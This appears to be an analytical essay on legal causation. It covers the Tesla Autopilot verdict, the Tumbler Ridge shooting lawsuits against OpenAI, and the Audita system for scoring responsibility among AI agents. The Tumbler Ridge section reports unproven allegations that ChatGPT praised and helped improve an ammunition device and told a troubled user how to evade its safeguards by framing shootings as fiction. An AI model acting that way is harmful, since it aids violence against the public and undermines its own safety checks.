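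However, the plaintiffs had to prove only that McGee would probably have looked up at some point in those 11 seconds, not that he would have left his phone alone. A driver steering by hand at 62 mph on an unlit road cannot look at the floor for long without drifting off the road. Automatic steering removed that pressure. McGee's habits also suggest that he relied on it. Autopilot was on for 84 to 91 per cent of his driving time, and he received a warning for inattention about every ten miles.

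The driver testified that he knew he was responsible for driving safely but also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. These statements are compatible. Bloom compared him to a ship's captain who is responsible for the voyage but trusts the first mate to step in. On this evidence, it seems somewhat more likely than not that he would have looked up in time if he had been steering without Autopilot. But this is a judgment about one man's habits, and nobody could test it the way Volvo tested its brakes after the Uber crash.

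Bloom's conclusion was more limited because she only had to decide whether a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiffs. She acknowledged that no design could have guaranteed that McGee would not reach for his phone, but held that the plaintiffs did not have to rule out that possibility with certainty.

McGee's speeding might be a but-for cause of Benavides's death even if it was not a but-for cause of the crash. If McGee had left the accelerator alone, the car would have been going 45 mph, the speed limit. It would still not have stopped for the sign, and it might not have braked for the Tahoe, so the collision would probably have happened anyway. But the car would have had only about half as much energy, and the Tahoe would not have hit Benavides and Angulo as hard.

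### The manual McGee did not read

The claim about warnings had a separate causation problem because McGee admitted that he had never read the manual, which contained several pages of warnings about Autopilot. Florida courts generally hold that an inadequate warning cannot have caused an injury if the user did not read it, much as the Louisiana court held in *Safeco*.

Florida makes an exception when the manufacturer is to blame for the user's failure to read the warning. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida let the claim proceed on this basis because Tesla supplied the manual only on the car's touchscreen and Cummings considered it hard to access. Tesla had a good reply, since McGee testified that he had not read the paper manuals for his other cars either. He probably would not have read a printed Tesla manual.

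The messages on the display, which told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, were harder to miss. Bloom held that they were closer to instructions than to warnings, because they did not say someone could be hurt or killed if he ignored them. Tesla thought the danger was too obvious to need stating. Even if Bloom was right, the plaintiffs still had to show that a blunter message would have changed what McGee did, and his 23 strikeouts suggest he did not take such messages very seriously.

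### From 33 per cent to $243 million

The jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and put the plaintiffs' full loss at $129 million. Under Florida law, Tesla owed compensatory damages only for its share of the fault. The table combines the jury's figures, taken from Tesla's motion, with the awards that Insurance Journal reported in February 2026.

| Loss | Full amount | Tesla's 33 per cent |
|---|---|---|
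| Benavides's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo's injuries | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.6 million |

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate anyone. That brought the total to about $243 million.

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant at the trial. He was the kind of absent party, or "empty chair", that the separate opinion in *Doull* had worried about. Blaming him did not clear Tesla, but it reduced the compensation Tesla owed by about $86 million. Under joint and several liability, the plaintiffs could have sought that money from Tesla too, minus whatever McGee had paid them. Under Florida's rule, they bore the risk that his settlement was worth less than his share.

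The but-for test cannot explain why the jury assigned Tesla 33 per cent of the fault. If McGee's inattention and a defect in Autopilot were both but-for causes, each was necessary for the harm, and one cannot be twice as necessary as the other. The jury had to compare how badly McGee and Tesla had behaved, or how much each had contributed in some looser sense. Tesla argued that McGee's share should have been much closer to 100 per cent, but offered no method for calculating it.

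The verdict also does not show which safeguards the jury blamed. The plaintiffs had criticized the missing road restriction, the attention monitor, the braking and warning systems, and the manual. The 33 per cent covers all of them together, so an engineer would learn very little from it about what to repair. Tesla argued that it should get a new trial if the evidence for even one of these theories was insufficient, because nobody could tell which one the jury had accepted.

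Being bystanders probably helped the plaintiffs. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the jury in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash cleared Tesla, but the driver in that case was a plaintiff and had been drinking. David Fischer similarly distinguished bystanders from careless users in the cases on unread warnings.

### The dispute over punitive damages

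Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. Among other things, it objected that the jury had valued the plaintiffs' losses at $20 million more than they had asked for. It also argued that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation a defendant actually has to pay, so the jury's percentage would limit the punitive damages as well as the compensation. That cap would be about $128 million, three times Tesla's share of the loss. A cap based on the full loss would be $387 million, well above the $200 million in punitive damages the jury awarded.

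Tesla also complained about the crash data evidence. Cummings told a Bloomberg podcast that someone had deleted data showing what the car had detected and that a forensic expert had recovered it. She said she thought the jury awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Tesla denied any cover-up and noted that Bloom had found no bad faith. During the trial, Bloom had ruled that this evidence was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that it suggested Tesla knew its design was defective. Tesla said this had prejudiced the jury on every issue.

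In February 2026, Bloom upheld the verdict. According to Insurance Journal, she said that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama (No. 26-10858). The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla.

One of these groups, the pro-business Washington Legal Foundation, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This does not follow, because punitive damages depend on how bad Tesla's own conduct was. The percentages only compare Tesla's fault with McGee's, which was very great. A company can behave very badly and still deserve the smaller share of the blame for a crash.

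A 2025 Florida decision, *Tesla v. Banner*, may help the company more. A state appeals court refused to allow punitive damages in another case about Autopilot, partly because Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misusing it. Tesla argues that the evidence in the two cases is materially identical and that a federal court applying Florida law must reach the same result. Florida law also allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of a disregard for human life comparable to manslaughter.

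If the Eleventh Circuit removed only the punitive damages, Tesla would still owe about $42.6 million, and the finding that it shared responsibility for the crash would stand. If the court ordered a new trial on liability, another jury would have to decide whether McGee would have looked up.

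## The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits: a threat flagged but not reported to police

The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting depend largely on what the police would have done if the threat had been reported to them. The Florida crash raised a similar question, because whether Tesla caused it depended partly on what the driver would have done in a different car.

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. The B.C. government (2026) put the number of wounded at 27. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account after its software flagged conversations about gun violence, but the company had not told the police.

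### What is agreed and what is disputed

Both sides agree on the basic events. In a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, OpenAI wrote that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Staff then reviewed it to decide whether Van Rootselaar had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They closed the account but did not refer her, because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Van Dort (2026) reports in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, reports that some of them urged the company to alert the Canadian police. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it did not know about that account until after the shooting.

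The plaintiffs allege instead that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). Some also allege that the global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators to protect the company's image, and that chief executive Sam Altman ratified the decision.

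Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. Kwon said the investigators report to him, not to Lehane, and that public relations played no part. In the statement Bond quotes, he did not say whether the investigators had recommended a report to police.

This dispute matters more for breach than for causation. If trained investigators wanted to call the police and someone overruled them to protect the company's reputation, it would be much easier to show that OpenAI acted unreasonably. But whoever made the decision, the police were not told about the threat.

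The plaintiffs also blame the chatbot's replies. The magazine Mother Jones, relying on unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT had called a 3D-printed ammunition device "super cute" and advised Van Rootselaar on making it work better. It also reported that the chatbot had told her how to get around its safeguards by describing shootings as fictional. The Canadian Press described both reports in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations.

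### Where the lawsuits stand

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in California on 29 April 2026. Their claims include negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, and product liability, according to their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026). Thirty more people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had caused these suits by leaving mediation. The province announced in July that it would sue, and said on 21 September that it had filed its suit in California.

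OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. It says the shooting involves the province's police, mental-health treatment, firearms rules and schools, and that the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, answered that OpenAI's decision not to report Van Rootselaar was made in the United States. No ruling on these motions had been reported as of 6 December.

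On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep all the chat logs secret and ordered their release on 8 December, except for narrow redactions and conversations about weapons and explosives. She called ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor with mental-health problems "a central issue in these cases".

### Five steps from a flag to a prevented shooting

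For OpenAI's warning system to prevent the attack, several things had to happen in order.

| Step | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software flagged the first account; OpenAI says it did not know of the second | Worked for the first account |
| Review | Employees read the conversations and disagreed about calling the police | Took place, but its conclusion is disputed |
| Decision to report | OpenAI closed the account and did not call the police | Failed to pass on the warning |
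| Police response | The police had no report to respond to | Never reached |
| Removal of the guns or the person | No officer could act on the flagged conversations | Never reached |

This is a dependent chain, like the monitor and the pharmacist. OpenAI could not seize a gun, and the police could not read the conversations unless someone sent them. Closing Van Rootselaar's account was not a substitute for a report. She moved to another ChatGPT account that OpenAI had not connected with her, so the closure may have made her harder to watch.

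The decision not to report is a but-for cause only if the later steps would have worked. In the pharmacy example, the monitor's vendor could show that no one was at the desk. OpenAI has no such simple fact, because the police never had a chance to act on a report from it. If evidence showed that they would have ignored the report, the case would start to resemble the example of the rental car with bad brakes and an inattentive driver.

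Plaintiffs who base their claim on the chatbot's replies have to show that the replies made a difference to Van Rootselaar, but not what the police would have done. If she would have attacked the school without any encouragement or advice, the replies were not a but-for cause, however bad they were. Similarly, cutting off the replies by blocking the second account would have prevented the attack only if she needed them.

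### What the police would have done

British Columbia argues in its complaint that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). To win on causation, the province will have to show that a call probably would have prevented it.

The police could have intervened in several ways. Canadian criminal law allows officers to seek a warrant to seize someone's guns when safety requires it. British Columbia's mental-health law allows them to take someone to a doctor if the person appears to have a mental disorder and is likely to endanger someone. A visit might also have alerted her family or led to closer supervision at school. But officers would have needed grounds for each formal step, and any intervention would have had to remain effective for eight months. Seizing guns, for example, would not have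 helped if she could later have found others.

The 1976 California case *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, better known for its ruling on the duty to warn, shows how a report to police can fail to prevent a killing. A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and the psychologist alerted the campus police. Officers detained the patient, decided he seemed rational, and released him. About two months later he killed her. OpenAI could fairly argue that the RCMP might likewise have spoken to Van Rootselaar, found her calm, and left.

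The plaintiffs could answer that a written record of her conversations would have been much stronger evidence than an interview. Officers could have compared what she told them with what she had told ChatGPT. The logs due for release should help show how convincing that comparison would have been. A named target, a date or a description of guns she had access to would have given the police more to act on than violent stories with no plan.

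OpenAI's requirement that a threat be imminent affects this argument in two ways, because a threat that is months away gives the police more time to prevent it but less reason to hurry and perhaps weaker grounds to detain anyone. The more vague and distant OpenAI makes the threat sound, the stronger its reasons for not reporting it and its argument that the police would have done nothing. The plaintiffs need to show that the conversations were specific enough to support both breach and causation.

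Police testimony about how officers normally handle such reports would be useful but open to bias, since officers may want to believe they would have stopped the attack if someone had told them. Records of how the same detachment treated similar threats before February 2026 would be better evidence, as would any earlier police dealings with Van Rootselaar's household. If officers already knew of a danger, another report might have finally prompted them to act, or their earlier response might suggest that they would have done little.

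A Canadian precedent may reduce what the plaintiffs have to prove. In *Hollis v. Dow Corning* (1995), a case from British Columbia, a manufacturer had not adequately warned surgeons that its breast implants could rupture. The manufacturer argued that the patient's surgeon might not have passed on a warning. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the patient did not have to prove that he would have. Otherwise she might have lost her claim against the surgeon because he had received no warning, and her claim against the manufacturer because he would not have passed one on. She still had to show that she would have refused the operation if she had known the risk.

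By the same reasoning, OpenAI should not escape liability by speculating that the police would have failed the victims. This is the plaintiffs' best legal answer on causation, but it would extend *Hollis* considerably. A surgeon has to tell the patient about a known risk, whereas the police have to decide whether a threat is real and what the law allows them to do about it. An officer could have acted properly and still not prevented the shooting.

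Canadian courts rarely relax the but-for test. In 2007 the Supreme Court suggested that a plaintiff might not have to meet it where nobody could prove what another person in the causal chain would have done. But in *Clements v. Clements* (2012) the court limited this exception to cases with two or more wrongdoers who can each point to another as the possible cause. The families probably can't use the exception if OpenAI is the only party they accuse of negligence.

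### Fifty-one per cent and forty-two per cent

A civil claimant must prove a claim on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely true than not. This standard becomes hard to meet when the claim depends on several uncertain events happening in sequence.

Suppose that three things had to go right for a report to prevent the shooting. The police had to take it seriously, they had to find a lawful way to remove the guns or get Van Rootselaar into custody or treatment, and that measure had to last until the danger passed. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, given that the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of preventing the shooting would have been 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. At 75 per cent for each step, it would have been about 42 per cent.

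These numbers are invented, but they show how little separates winning from losing. The table applies them to a loss of $10 million.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance that all three succeed | Award under the usual rule | Value of the lost chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | $10 million | $7.3 million |
| 80% | 51% | $10 million | $5.1 million |
| 75% | 42% | Nothing | $4.2 million |
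| 50% | 12.5% | Nothing | $1.25 million |

Each step needs a probability of about 79.4 per cent before the whole chain passes 50 per cent. Nobody can estimate a police response that precisely, so two reasonable judges could hear the same witnesses and disagree about whether the families should recover full damages or none.

If each of the three steps had a 75 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that all three would have succeeded is only 42 per cent. A juror who judged the steps separately might find each one likely to succeed and wrongly conclude that the police probably would have prevented the shooting. OpenAI's lawyers would therefore want jurors to consider the whole sequence at once.

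The plaintiffs could reply that a single sequence leaves out other ways to prevent the attack. Suppose the police had two independent options, seizing the guns and arranging treatment, and each required two steps that each had a 75 per cent chance of success. Each option would then have about a 56 per cent chance of working, and the chance that at least one worked would be about 81 per cent. If there was also a 75 per cent chance that the police would take the report seriously, the overall chance of preventing the attack would be about 61 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for the single sequence. The plaintiffs therefore have good reason to describe everything the police could have tried, and OpenAI has good reason to ask how each attempt might have failed. The 61 per cent figure is somewhat high because the options would not be fully independent. An officer who saw no grounds for seizing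 guns might see none for treatment either.

### Paying for a lost chance

Some courts soften the all-or-nothing rule by treating a lost chance of avoiding harm as a loss in itself. Most of these cases concern patients whose doctors diagnosed them too late.

In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the Massachusetts court that later decided *Doull* considered the case of a doctor who had failed to diagnose a man's stomach cancer. The jury found that the man had a 37.5 per cent chance of survival at the time of the doctor's negligence. He would probably have died even without the negligence, so under the ordinary but-for test his family would have recovered nothing for his death. The court allowed an award of $328,125, which was 37.5 per cent of the $875,000 at which the jury valued the full loss. It limited its decision to medical malpractice.

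American courts that accept this kind of claim have nearly all kept it within medicine. The commentary to the Third Restatement gives some reasons. Patients hire doctors to improve their chances, so a lost chance is a loss of what the doctor agreed to protect. Good statistics often exist on how many patients survive with prompt treatment. Courts also worry that a general rule would allow a claim whenever a careless act slightly raised the risk of harm.

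None of this helps the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs much. The victims had not hired OpenAI to protect them, and nobody has statistics on how often reporting a threat to the police saves lives. The two most likely sources of law are also unfavorable. In *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991), a California appeals court rejected lost-chance claims even for patients. The Supreme Court of Canada declined to adopt them in *Laferrière v. Lawson* (1991), a Quebec case about a doctor who had not told a patient that she had cancer.

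English law has an exception that fits these facts more closely. In *Allied Maples v. Simmons & Simmons* (1995), a law firm had failed to warn a client about a risk in a business purchase. The client had to prove that it probably would have tried to negotiate better terms, but it needed to show only a real and substantial chance that the seller would have agreed. The court applied the lower standard to the seller's response because it was someone else's decision, as the police response to a report would have been. But English courts have used the rule mainly for financial losses and have not extended it to ordinary claims for physical injury.

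There is still a good argument for compensating lost chances when a company repeatedly makes the same kind of decision. Suppose each report OpenAI failed to make would have had a 42 per cent chance of preventing an attack. Under the usual rule, OpenAI would owe nothing, although reporting would have prevented about two attacks in five. At 51 per cent, it would pay for all the attacks, including the nearly half that reporting would not have stopped. Proportional awards would come closer to the harm the company's decisions caused over time. But courts would have to put a percentage on what the police would have done in every case, and the evidence can't support one.

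### Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn

For the negligence claim to succeed, the plaintiffs would have to show that OpenAI had a legal duty to act, even if it were certain that a phone call to police would have saved eight lives. People generally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's violence, even when helping would be easy.

*Tarasoff* is the best-known exception. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. It based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court found no duty to warn when a young offender had threatened to kill an unspecified child in the neighbourhood and did so after his release. The plaintiffs could compare their case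 to *Tarasoff* if Van Rootselaar named people or the school in June 2025, but OpenAI would rely on *Thompson* if she wrote only about shootings in general.

Whether a chatbot company resembles a therapist is an open question. OpenAI did not examine or treat Van Rootselaar, and its staff saw only text. But ChatGPT held long conversations with her about private matters, and the company employed people to look for signs of violence in them. Bond reports that, after the first lawsuits, OpenAI said it notifies the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The plaintiffs may argue that a company that takes on this task must do it carefully. Courts usually require more, such as proof that someone relied on the company's efforts or that those efforts increased the danger.

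The argument would not be easy to make under Canadian law either. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a private party did not owe a duty to road users whom a drunken guest might injure. But it recognised that some businesses, such as bars that profit from serving alcohol, have responsibilities to the public. OpenAI earns money from ChatGPT and can monitor its use, so the plaintiffs could argue that it is more like a bar than a party host.

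They could also avoid part of the problem by focusing on what ChatGPT did. Companies generally have to take care that their products do not create dangers. If ChatGPT helped Van Rootselaar with a weapon or encouraged her, OpenAI would have helped create the risk, and it could not simply argue that it had no duty to rescue anyone.

No statute clearly required companies to report such threats at the time. CIPPIC says that companies decide for themselves whether to report, without public accountability when they get it wrong. A legislature could impose a duty to report, but a court would still have to determine whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the harm.

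### When the final act is a crime

OpenAI could also argue that Van Rootselaar's decision to kill people cut off the company's responsibility. Someone else's deliberate crime usually limits an earlier wrongdoer's liability more than a mistake would. But this argument is weak when the earlier wrongdoer had a duty to guard against that very crime.

In *Stansbie v. Troman*, a 1948 English case, a decorator left a customer's house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief stole some jewellery. The decorator had to pay, because the point of locking the door was to keep thieves out. American law has a similar rule. Under the Second Restatement, a third person's crime does not excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent.

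If the law requires OpenAI to report credible threats of gun violence, a shooting by the person who made the threat is the kind of harm that duty is meant to prevent. The plaintiffs say the software had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning" (*OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, The Straits Times, 2026). After such a flag, the company would struggle to argue that a shooting was unforeseeable. It could still argue that eight months was a long time between the flag and the shooting, or that the conversations concerned a different kind of attack.

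OpenAI's argument is stronger for the chatbot's milder replies, because a cheerful remark about a gadget does not make mass murder a likely result unless the conversation had already made the danger clear. The argument would be weaker for advice on making the ammunition device work better. A court might also find that OpenAI caused part of the harm but assign most of the fault to the killer, as the jury in *Benavides* did with the driver.

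### The costs of reporting more

OpenAI has changed its approach since the shooting. Ann O'Leary, its vice-president of global policy, wrote in the letter to Solomon that the company had worked with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement to refine its criteria. She said it would refer Van Rootselaar's messages to the police if it found them today, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Altman told the town in a letter that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

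The plaintiffs may not be able to use these statements as admissions. American federal courts generally do not accept later safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence, because doing so could discourage companies from making them. In British Columbia, a statute prevents courts from treating an apology as an admission of fault. A decision to report today also does not prove that the old threshold was unreasonable, because the people who wrote it did not know how this case would end.

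A lower threshold for reporting users to police can cause harms that no jury will see in a case about one missed report. Suppose a company's staff review 10,000 accounts with violent conversations in a year, and 10 of the users would go on to attack someone. Reporting all of them would include every attacker, but 9,990 of the reports would concern people who were never going to hurt anyone. Some would be novelists, and others would be angry or ill. A visit from armed officers can be frightening and occasionally dangerous, and people with violent thoughts might stop telling a chatbot, or anyone else, about them.

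Too many reports would also make each one less useful. If officers had to sort through thousands of them, the chance that they would take the right one seriously might fall from 80 to 40 per cent, and the chance of preventing the attack in the earlier example would fall from 51 to about 26 per cent. Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Solomon has asked OpenAI to review every message it flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP. That might identify someone dangerous, but it could also give the police a large number of messages to read.

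The plaintiffs have a good answer, because they do not need a rule requiring OpenAI to report everyone. On their account, software had flagged this user, a team had read her conversations, and investigators had recommended calling the police. Reporting the few accounts that reach that stage should do much less harm than reporting all 10,000. If investigators did make that recommendation, OpenAI would need a better reason for rejecting it than the general danger of over-reporting.

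The Canadian law professor Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, would rather have companies disclose more about how they handle such cases than send more conversations to the police. Published figures could help with causation as well as privacy. If OpenAI disclosed how many accounts it refers to the police, and the police disclosed how often a referral leads them to visit someone, seize a gun or make an arrest, a court could use those figures instead of invented percentages.

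## Audita: computing responsibility from the records of AI agents

When every participant in an incident is software, an investigator may be able to rerun the incident with one thing changed, which nobody can do to find out how the police would have handled a report from OpenAI in June 2025. *Audita* (2026), by Zhixu Du and Yiran Chen of Duke University, describes a system that does this for groups of AI agents that give each other commands, such as a planning program and the factory robots it directs. The system gives each participant a score for its part in the harm and a separate finding on whether it broke a rule, whereas most earlier tools identify a single culprit.

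### Correcting two failures together

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified a definition of cause that he had developed with Judea Pearl, and Audita uses the simplified version. A set of events caused an outcome if three things are true:

- The events and the outcome all happened.
- Changing the events would have prevented the outcome, if necessary while we hold some other facts as they actually were.
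- No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

In the original pharmacy pipeline, F's failure is a but-for cause, so it is a cause by itself. Correcting only M or only H would not have stopped the reply, but correcting both would have. M's and H's failures are therefore a cause together, and each is part of that cause.

Holding facts fixed handles pre-emption, as in the case of the two faulty agents that both order the deletion of a database. The first command is not a but-for cause, because the second would have deleted the database a minute later. But the second command did not delete anything. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the first command, the database survives, so the first command is a cause. The second command is not a cause, because the first deletes the database whatever the second agent does.

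The older definition also let an investigator give other facts values they never had, which could produce odd results. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, only A's voters are causes of the victory. If a third candidate stands and gets no votes, B's two voters also become causes of A's victory, because the investigator can suppose that eight of A's voters switched to the third candidate. The 2015 version avoids this because nobody actually switched.

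### Scores that add up to two

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* replaced the yes-or-no answer with a degree of responsibility. An event that is not a cause scores 0. A cause scores 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the fewest other changes needed before the event makes a difference. F's failure needs no other change, so F scores 1. M's failure makes a difference only once H is at the desk, so *k* is 1 and M scores 1/2. H scores 1/2 for the same reason.

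| Pipeline, when every safeguard fails | F | M | H | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F alone, or M and H together | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Three independent backups | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Two of three votes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 1/2 |

Each score measures how close the outcome came to depending on a given event. An outcome can depend fully on several events at once, so the scores need not sum to one. In Chockler and Halpern's election example, if a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters scores 1, since any one of them could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each voter scores 1/6.

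In a voting pipeline, each miss scores 1 divided by the number of votes the pipeline fell short by. The same method applies to the mill owners in *Warren*. If there were 26 equal discharges and 15 were enough to ruin the land, 12 owners would have had to stop to save it, so each scores 1/12.

M would have scored 1 if H had been at the desk. H's absence still helps M's vendor by halving that score, but the vendor stays on the list of causes. An engineer who looked for any score above zero would find all three of the pharmacy's failures, whereas the but-for test would find only F's.

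Chockler and Halpern also suggest using the score to measure how well a system tolerates faults. The pharmacy would score its safeguards on the nights when they block a dangerous reply. If F, M and H all work, the reply stays blocked unless F and one of the others fail, so each scores 1/2 for the block. Once the desk is empty, only F blocks the reply, so its score rises to 1. The pharmacy could notice this a month before the accident if its records show whether anyone is at the desk.

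These scores assume the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is the score an agent should have expected on average, given what it knew before acting. If only one rifle in a firing squad of ten is loaded and no marksman knows which, the marksman with the loaded rifle scores 1 for responsibility and the others score 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

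Blame in this sense can be tiny for anyone whose work has a backup. Suppose M's vendor thought there was a 1 per cent chance that F would be off and, independently, a 90 per cent chance that the desk would be staffed. The vendor's degree of blame for missing the reply would be 0.01 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2), or just under 0.01. A court hearing a negligence claim would probably find that too lenient, since the pharmacy bought the monitor for the rare nights when F was off.

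### From messages to a verdict

In Audita, each agent signs every message it sends, cites the earlier messages it was acting on, and states what effect the message should have. A recorder seals the messages in batches with a code computed from their contents, so anyone who holds the code can tell if someone later changes or deletes a message. The operator, the vendors, the insurer and the regulator can all hold a copy. After an accident, the investigator defines the harm as a condition, such as a robot coming within half a metre of a person, and Audita follows the citations backwards from there.

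Next, Audita checks whether each command took effect. If an agent ordered a robot to speed up but someone had locked the robot's motor, Audita removes the order from the list of possible causes, even if it was reckless. It then scores the remaining commands under Halpern's definition. It can also score a failure to act if a registered duty required the action, such as a supervisor's duty to order a halt when a person walks in.

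Audita then reruns the incident without each suspected cause. It reports the cause only if the harm disappears or becomes less likely by a margin chosen in advance.

Audita's verdict covers the duties each participant had, whether it breached them, how far it caused the harm, and how serious the harm was. Du and Chen modelled these four parts on negligence law. Suppose one agent garbles an order and two others pass it on unchanged. All three score 1 for causation, because the order would not have gone through if any one of them had been missing. But only the first breached a duty, and Audita marks the others as conduits. Audita can also report a breach that made no difference, like the one the jury found in *Doull*.

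In the pharmacy case, Audita's causal finding depends on how the pharmacy wrote its list of duties. Audita counts a failure to act only if a duty was in force at the time. If the pharmacy had registered a duty to stay at the desk, M and H would score 1/2 each. If it had registered only a duty to answer flags, Audita would have no entry for the empty desk, because there was no flag to answer. M's silence would then score 1 or 0, depending on whether the replay assumed that someone would have answered a flag.

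The two faulty agents raise a different difficulty. The slower agent's command deleted nothing, so Audita removes it before scoring. If the replay then leaves out both commands, the database survives, but that does not show that removing the first command alone would have saved it. If the replay includes the slower command, the database is lost anyway, so the first command fails the test. An investigator could hold fixed the fact that the slower command deleted nothing, as Halpern does, but should then report doing so. Du and Chen's own pre-emption cases avoid the problem because a supervisor had already halted the pre-empted command.

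### When the scores match the NESS test

Du and Chen prove that, under certain conditions, Audita identifies the same causes as the NESS test. The pharmacy case illustrates why. Two minimal sets of actual failures were each sufficient for the harm, one containing F's and M's failures and the other containing F's and H's. Preventing the harm requires correcting at least one failure in each set, either F's alone or M's and H's together. These two options correspond to the two causes under Halpern's definition, which together contain exactly the failures in the minimal sets.

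The general proof shows that a failure belongs to a smallest repair exactly when it is a NESS cause. If a failure belongs to a smallest repair, correcting it must break some sufficient set that the rest of the repair leaves intact. The failure is therefore a member of that set, and so a NESS cause. Conversely, if a failure is in a sufficient set, we can break each of the other sufficient sets by correcting a failure outside the first set, and then break the first set by correcting the chosen failure. No other correction in the repair breaks the first set, so the chosen failure is part of a cause.

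The proof works only for models in which an additional failure can never prevent the harm. All of Du and Chen's scenarios meet this condition, but real safeguards may not. If F would also have blocked a later message telling the customer to call an ambulance, F's failure could both help cause the injury and help limit it. Halpern proved a similar match in 2008, also under certain conditions.

The proof also treats every failure as either present or absent, so it doesn't show a disagreement with Wright over errors of different sizes. In the pipeline that adds up risk scores, correcting F's larger error alone would have blocked the reply. Wright would still count M's smaller error as a cause, but the 2015 definition does not, whatever size F's error could have been. Halpern admits, in a similar example about two polluters, that the right answer is unclear and that the law would typically count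 the smaller polluter too.

In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) computed the NESS test directly by translating it into a logic program that can distinguish duplicative causes from pre-empted conditions.

The match with the NESS test supports Du and Chen's claim that lawyers would recognise what Audita computes, but only as to which failures count as causes. The NESS test does not measure degrees of causation, so a lawyer who accepts that M's silence was a cause has no particular reason to accept the figure of 1/2.

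### The experiments

In the first experiment, six language-model agents worked on school maths problems: a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers, and a verifier. Du and Chen ran three sets of 480 cases, planted faults, and used replay to work out which agents were responsible when the group failed. They compared several methods by adding up the differences between each method's scores and the correct ones.

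The second experiment used CulpaBench, a benchmark Du and Chen built from simulated accidents in a factory with several robots. The table gives the average error over five types of accident, with 300 examples of each.

| Method | Error on maths failures | Error on CulpaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge that reads the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Removing one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
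| Shapley values, a way of sharing out credit | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita with duties and the correct answers | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| Audita with duties but no correct answers | 0.159 | Not reported |

The version that could not see the correct answers to the maths problems did about as well as the one that could. The difference between 0.159 and 0.170 is well within the variation between the three sets. This result matters because nobody has an answer key in real use.

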